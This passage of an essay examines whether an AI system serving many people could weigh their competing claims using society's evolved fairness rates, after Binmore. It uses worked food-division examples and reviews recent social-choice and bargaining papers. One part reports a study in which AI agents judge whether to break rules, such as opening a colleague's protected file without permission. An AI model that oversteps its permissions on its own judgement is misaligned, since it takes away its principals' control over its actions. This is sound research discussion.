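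Ślepowroński proposes keeping fairness local. Towns, professional associations and similar groups would use it for questions such as who qualifies for a shared resource, while markets, courts and central governments handled the rest. This suits Binmore's account of where fairness came from, and people in a small group are more likely to share a rate. But a village can also agree on a rate that keeps some families at the bottom. To guard against this, Ślepowroński wants higher authorities to guarantee basic rights, including the right to leave. A right to leave would improve those families' bargaining position, much as having somewhere else to go improved Eve's. But the people who write such guarantees have to decide that a caste system is wrong even where everyone living under it accepts the same rate, and they can't get that judgement from the rate.

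## Could an AI that serves many people use society's rates?

Suppose a village asks an AI system to divide its stored food in a way that serves everyone. Grain that goes to Adam can't go to Eve, so the system needs a way to weigh his gain against hers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that once an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it with what people want becomes a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Developers usually align large AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. According to the paper, this method largely doesn't address what to do when preferences conflict.

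Designers who do face the question often get their weights by rescaling. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this for policies on who receives a donated heart. Each person has a list of numbers showing how much each feature of an outcome matters to them. The method divides each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) and then averages the results. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (1, 0) become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which average to (0.8, 0.4).

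The influence this gives each person depends on the units of the features, so it doesn't guarantee everyone an equal say. Suppose the second number is the value of cutting the wait for a heart by a year. If we count in months instead, a person's list (3, 4) becomes (3, 1/3). After rescaling, that person has about two thirds more influence than before, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Binmore's theory suggests a less arbitrary source of weights. If the villagers already share a rate of comparison, the system could use it, and they would be more likely to accept the result. This is an inference from his theory, and no published AI proposal appears to use evolved rates of his kind. The closest seems to be resource-rational contractualism. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI systems approximate the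 agreement that the affected people would reach under ideal conditions, using less demanding methods when a full simulation isn't worth the effort. One such method is to store "welfare trade-off ratios" from earlier bargains and apply them to new cases.

Levine and colleagues cite *Natural Justice* as one of their inspirations. But they suggest weighting everyone's welfare equally as a reasonable default, and don't rely on cultural evolution to set the ratios. Their ratios also measure how much weight one person gives another's welfare, which is closer to sympathy than to empathy. A designer who wanted Binmore's rates could try to learn them from people, calculate where they will settle, or fix them at their present values.

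### Learning the rate from what people call fair

Suppose the village has 21 units of food and everyone says it is fair for Adam to get 12 and Eve 9. As before, Adam's utility is the amount he gets and Eve's is the square root of the amount she gets. If the villagers are egalitarians, his 12 utils count the same as her 3, so their rate is four. If they are utilitarians, their rate is six, because when Eve has nine units, a little more food raises her utility a sixth as much as it raises Adam's.

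The system can't tell from this one judgement which rate is right, and a wrong choice matters as soon as the supply changes. Suppose the villagers are egalitarians with a rate of four, but the system treats them as utilitarians with a rate of six. When the supply falls to 12 units, the villagers expect Adam to get 8 and Eve 4, but the system gives him 3 and her 9. When it falls to 5 units, they expect Adam to get 4 and Eve 1, but the system gives all 5 to Eve.

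A second judgement helps. If the villagers also say that 8 and 4 is fair when there are 12 units, the egalitarian reading gives a rate of four both times, while the utilitarian reading gives six and then four, so only the egalitarian reading fits a constant rate. But Binmore expects rates to vary with context, and if the rate can differ at each supply, both readings fit every judgement. The designer would therefore need several judgements from the same people, about the same kind of problem, over a period short enough for the rate to stay constant.

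The system also needs information about what people would get without an agreement. If Adam could get 3 units on his own, his gain would be 9 instead of 12, and the egalitarian rate would be three, while the utilitarian rate would still be six.

A safer method would be to measure the rate separately by asking people about imaginary gambles on being Adam or Eve. If someone's answers show a rate of four and they call 12 and 9 fair, the system can conclude that they are egalitarian. An AI assistant could ask thousands of people such questions cheaply, though they might answer carelessly because the gambles can never happen.

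The answers will also differ from person to person. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, offers a way to combine them, although he works with people's preferences about what happens to others, not empathetic preferences. He starts from the principle that society should follow Eve's own preference when a choice affects only what happens to her. He proves that, under some standard assumptions about how people and society treat risk, society must then maximise a weighted sum of the utilities people get from their own outcomes. What people want for each other can affect only the weights.

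Mori sets the weights using the geometric mean of everyone's ratios. If Adam treats one of Eve's utils as worth two of his, and Eve treats it as worth eight of his, the geometric mean is the square root of 16, which is four. The rate is still four if we instead measure what one of Adam's utils is worth in Eve's, whereas an ordinary average would give a different rate in each direction. The average of two and eight is five, but the average of the reversed ratios, a half and an eighth, corresponds to a rate of 3.2.

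This formula fits Binmore's theory well, at least in the food example. With 12 units and an enforcer, Adam and Eve can have different rates in an empathy equilibrium as long as the rates multiply to 16. The geometric mean of any such pair is 4, which is the rate they would have if they agreed. A system might therefore recover a common rate from landlords and tenants whose rates had come to differ.

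But one extreme answer can move a geometric mean a long way. If Adam valued Eve's utils at a hundredth of his own and she still said eight, the mean would be about 0.28. Mori assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, which he admits is a strong assumption.

### Calculating where the rate will settle

The designer could instead ignore people's current views and calculate the rate that Binmore expects them to reach. Once the rate has fully adapted, the egalitarian and utilitarian rules both give the Nash solution, so the system can maximise the product of the gains without calculating the rate. With 21 units, it would give Adam 14 and Eve 7, which corresponds to a rate of about 5.3.

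This is easy to express in machine learning terms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats a bargaining problem as an optimisation with several objectives and a reference point, and Nash's rule as one way to combine those objectives into a single number. The system needs only people's utilities and what they would get without an agreement as inputs.

But the designer wanted society's rates because people accept them, and the villagers don't yet accept this one. They think Eve should have 9 units, and the system would give her 7 based on a conjecture about what their grandchildren will find fair. Anyone who objects to letting bargaining power set the rate would object even more to an AI that speeds up the process.

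Levine and colleagues also suggest the Nash product as a measure of the ideal agreement, but they want the system to take the cost of its own thinking into account. It chooses the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method).

Subtracting a penalty for computing brings back the problem of units. Suppose a rule of thumb splits 12 units equally, for a product of about 14.7, while simulating a bargain gives a division of 8 and 4, for a product of 16. If the penalty for the simulation is 2 more than for the rule of thumb, an improvement of 1.3 doesn't justify it. Multiplying all of Eve's utility numbers by four changes nothing about her, but it raises the improvement to 5.2, which makes the simulation worth running. Nash's rule avoids comparisons between people only as long as we compare products with one another. A designer could avoid the difficulty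 by calculating the percentage improvement, about 9 per cent in either case, and deciding how much computing that is worth.

### Freezing the rate while the AI creates more to share

Perhaps the AI helps the village most by increasing the harvest. The designer could keep the villagers' present rate of four and use it to divide the extra harvest. Binmore thinks fairness evolved for this kind of situation, in which people apply an existing rate to a new problem.

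The choice of rule then greatly affects how much Eve gets. With a harvest of 21 units, the utilitarian rule gives her 4 and the egalitarian rule gives her 9. If the AI raised the harvest to 100 units, the utilitarian rule would still give her 4, while the egalitarian rule would give her about 67.

In Binmore's theory, the utilitarian rule applies if there is an all-powerful, benign enforcer, and the egalitarian rule applies if there is none. An AI that controls the food store and that nobody can overrule might be such an enforcer. Eve would then get none of the extra 88 units. Behind the veil, she would still have chosen the utilitarian contract, because it is worth an average of 52 empathetic units, while the egalitarian one is worth about 33.

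Most real systems would not meet the condition, because the companies that run them have their own interests. Eve may also be able to switch to another service or persuade her neighbours to turn the system off. If the AI only gives advice, nobody enforces anything, so the theory points to the egalitarian division.

The same system, serving the same people, should therefore cut Eve's share of 21 units from 9 to 4 once it gets control of the lock on the store. Few designers would want to justify this to Eve, so they might add a guarantee that nobody does too badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to do this when utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. The paper represents each policy by its effects on the people concerned, then finds the policy with the highest total welfare among those that keep harm to individuals or groups within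 set limits. It illustrates such methods with people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, language-model answers and trolley problems.

The village could use the same idea to guarantee Eve the 7 units she would get by bargaining, which would change the utilitarian division from 17 and 4 to 14 and 7. But the rate doesn't determine what the guarantee should be, so somebody has to choose it.

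A frozen rate also goes out of date. If the supply stays at 21 units and the villagers' own rate moves to 5.3, they will think Eve should get 7 units under either rule, but the system will still give her 4 or 9. The designer can update the rate, but each update brings in any changes in people's bargaining positions since the last one.

### Different rates, false reports and feedback

A system that serves two villages, one with a rate of four and one with a rate of six, can use each village's own rate for disputes within that village, but it has no rate for a dispute between them. Averaging the two rates would give a result that neither village would recognise as fair by its own standards.

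Language models may already do something like this. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model could offer a "view from everywhere". Rawls asked people to forget who they were, whereas a model has no class, family or nationality to forget and has learned from the writings of people in many different positions. Neuman's project compares how people, base models and fine-tuned models judge moral dilemmas when the identities involved are varied. Neuman also warns that apparent impartiality could be misleading. The model might only be averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating language that its later training rewarded, and one moderate answer can hide conflicts between the values of different groups. An average of several societies' rates would hide their differences in the same way.

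People may also lie. Adam knows that he is Adam when the AI asks him, so he gains by understating how much Eve's utils should count. Calculating the Nash solution doesn't remove the problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that Nash's rule gives people a smaller share if they are cautious about risk, so Eve has a reason to seem less cautious than she is. If she convinces the AI that she values every unit of food equally, she gets 6 of the 12 units instead of 4. The AI could watch her choices instead of asking her, but she may choose differently once she knows it is watching.

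A system that learns from custom can also change it. Suppose the AI divides 21 units by the utilitarian rule at a rate of four, and gives Adam 17 and Eve 4 for years. A later system infers a rate from the records as if people had been following the egalitarian rule. It gets 8.5, a rate that neither the villagers nor the first system ever used. If the supply then falls to 12 units, the later system gives Eve about 1.5.

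*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies this kind of loop theoretically. In its setup, developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own outputs, after groups with different preferences have selected the ones they like. When the groups want very different things, the model ends up maximising a weighted Nash product. With weights of 70 and 30 per cent, for example, it produces what the first group likes 70 per cent of the time. This prediction was very accurate in the paper's simulations when the groups' favourite outputs were far apart. Repeated selection can therefore lead to a Nash-like compromise without anyone designing it, but the weights come from the selection process, so if Adam's friends do most of the selecting, the model will mostly produce what they like.

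AI can also affect bargaining directly. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) reports that people increasingly use AI agents as intermediaries in supply contracts, legal disputes and diplomacy. It warns that models trained on human negotiations reproduce their mistakes, biases and inequalities of power, and it uses the Nash solution as the standard for correcting them. This could remove the effects of a negotiator's bad judgement but would not remove the effects of power, because the Nash solution still depends on what each side can get without an agreement. An AI that helps Adam farm alone raises what he can get without one, and so changes the rate Binmore's theory predicts.

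### Other ways to set the weights

A designer who finds this too unreliable can choose a scale directly. *Relative utilitarianism* gives each person a utility of 0 for no agreement and 1 for the best outcome they could get, then maximises the sum. With 12 units of food, the best outcome is worth 12 of Adam's original utils to him and about 3.5 of Eve's to her, so the rate is about 3.5. Maximising the sum then gives Adam 9 units and Eve 3.

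Peitler argues for this rule in *Rational Bargaining* (2024). Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people with equal claims. Nash's rule requires a coin toss. But an arbitrator who obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can't think the toss better than both of its possible results, because its value is the average of theirs. Peitler turns this into two conditions. An option that is best without lotteries must still be best when lotteries are allowed, and any lottery between two equally good options must be as good as they are. Together with efficiency, symmetry and other standard conditions, these lead to relative utilitarianism.

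Many people will feel that tossing a coin is fairer than handing the object to someone. Peitler replies that they may be thinking of the toss's other advantages, since people like to be seen to have had a chance and a coin prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. He asks whether the toss would still seem better if an unbiased arbitrator did it in secret. His reply is good if fairness concerns only the outcomes people get, but someone who thinks each person is owed a chance will still want the toss, even in secret.

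Relative utilitarianism also makes the weights depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a neighbour offers Eve 48 units on condition that Adam gets nothing. The rule does not select this option, but Eve's best possible outcome is now twice as good in her own utils, so each of her utils counts for half as much. Her share of the 12 units falls from 3 to 0.75. An AI that keeps discovering new options would keep changing the weights.

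Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, use a different scale for two people. They score an option for each person by the share of all the options that are no better for that person. Their compromise is the option with the highest lower score. If the options are all the ways to divide 12 units between Adam and Eve without waste, an equal split is at least as good for each of them as half of the options. Any other split lowers one person's score, so the compromise is 6 each, whatever their attitudes to risk.

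The "multimatum" is a procedure for reaching this compromise. Adam offers a set of divisions, and Eve either picks one or makes a counteroffer, which must contain at least as large a share of all possible divisions as his offer. Adam must then pick from her set. Suppose he offers only the divisions that give her 4 units or less, which make up a third of all the divisions. She can counter with the third that gives him 4 or less. He then picks 4 for himself, which leaves her 8. He does best to offer every division that gives her up to 6 units. She takes 6, since a counteroffer could get her no more.

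An AI could run this procedure without knowing anyone's preferences, so people would have nothing to misreport. But the procedure works only for two people, and somebody has to decide how to measure the set of options. Echenique and Núñez allow almost any measure. If we spread the options evenly over Eve's utility instead of over amounts of food, the compromise becomes 9 for Adam and 3 for Eve.

Peitler also designed a procedure for any number of people. Everyone proposes an outcome and says how good it is for each person on the scale from 0 to 1. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total goes to a vote. Each person can accept it, or reject it and get something worth exactly what the proposer said the outcome was worth to them. If Adam claims that his plan is worth 0.9 to Eve when it is worth only 0.5, she rejects it and gets 0.9, while he gets only what he would have had without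 an agreement. This discourages exaggeration, but people need to know a good deal about each other's utilities to make accurate proposals.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory uses the same scale from 0 to 1 but gives people equal scores instead of maximising the total. It relates to relative utilitarianism as Binmore's egalitarian rule relates to his utilitarian one. The table shows how the four rules divide 12 units.

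| Rule | What counts as the same for both | Adam, Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | Going from no agreement to one's best outcome | 9, 3 |
| Nash product | Increasing one's gain by the same percentage | 8, 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Going from no agreement to one's best outcome | about 7.4, 4.6 |
| Multimatum | Doing at least as well as the same share of the options | 6, 6 |

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable if a common unit can measure them all. In the simplest case, one more unit of some good always adds one util for everybody, but they extend this to any standard change in the situation. They show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product all add up comparable utilities but use different units. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so the unit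 for the Nash product is a percentage increase. At the division of 8 and 4, one per cent of Adam's gain is 0.08 utils and one per cent of Eve's is 0.02, which gives the same rate of four as before.

Caradonna and Raines also prove that when people's preferences over gambles vary enough, these three methods and simple combinations of them are the only ones of this kind. This narrows the designer's choice considerably, but they say that economic or moral considerations must decide between units when several are available. Binmore's theory could be read as a claim about which unit people already use.

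### Experiments with veils and simulated bargains

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can use ideas from the contract tradition, although not Binmore's rates. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues reported five studies with about 2,500 people in *Using the veil of ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. Those behind the veil, who didn't know their position in the group, were more likely to choose a principle that put the worst-off first. Attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain this. Participants who had chosen behind the veil were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning how it affected them.

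This is awkward for Binmore's account of enforcement, which would lead us to expect a utilitarian choice, since the assistant carries out whatever principle people choose. He could answer that people brought in habits from everyday life, where nobody enforces fairness. The studies didn't measure participants' rates of comparison, so they can't show whether participants would have accepted an unequal division based on those rates.

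Levine and colleagues tested models instead of people. They wrote 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when it couldn't reach the colleague to ask. In the hard stories, breaking the rule did little harm and benefited everyone, including the person the rule protected. In the easy ones, breaking the rule did more harm and helped only the rule-breaker. Four models from 2025 answered under four sets of instructions.

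Models told to follow rules did well on the easy stories and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text, which takes time and money. Models told to choose either method fell in between, usually following rules in the easy stories and more often simulating a negotiation in the hard ones.

These results show that models can follow the procedure, but they are weaker evidence about whether the procedure is fair. Levine and colleagues defined the right answer as the one that benefits everybody, and told the models that simulated a negotiation to look for that answer. In a 2024 test where groups' interests conflicted, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred Nash's choice to the utilitarian one more strongly than people did, but often missed the proposal that both rules recommended.

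*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) instead has several agents deliberate to align language models with collective values. Its instructions include opposed aims, such as avoiding every risk and embracing high risks. An agent representing cautious Eve could bargain this way with one representing Adam, but if both bargained well, Nash's theory predicts that Eve would still get 4 units out of 12.

Judging the stories about breaking rules doesn't require a rate of comparison, because everyone gains in the hard ones. To test whether an AI could use society's rates, researchers would need cases where more for Adam means less for Eve. They could measure a community's rate with imaginary gambles, let the AI divide 12, 21 and 100 units, and ask people in both positions whether they accept the results.
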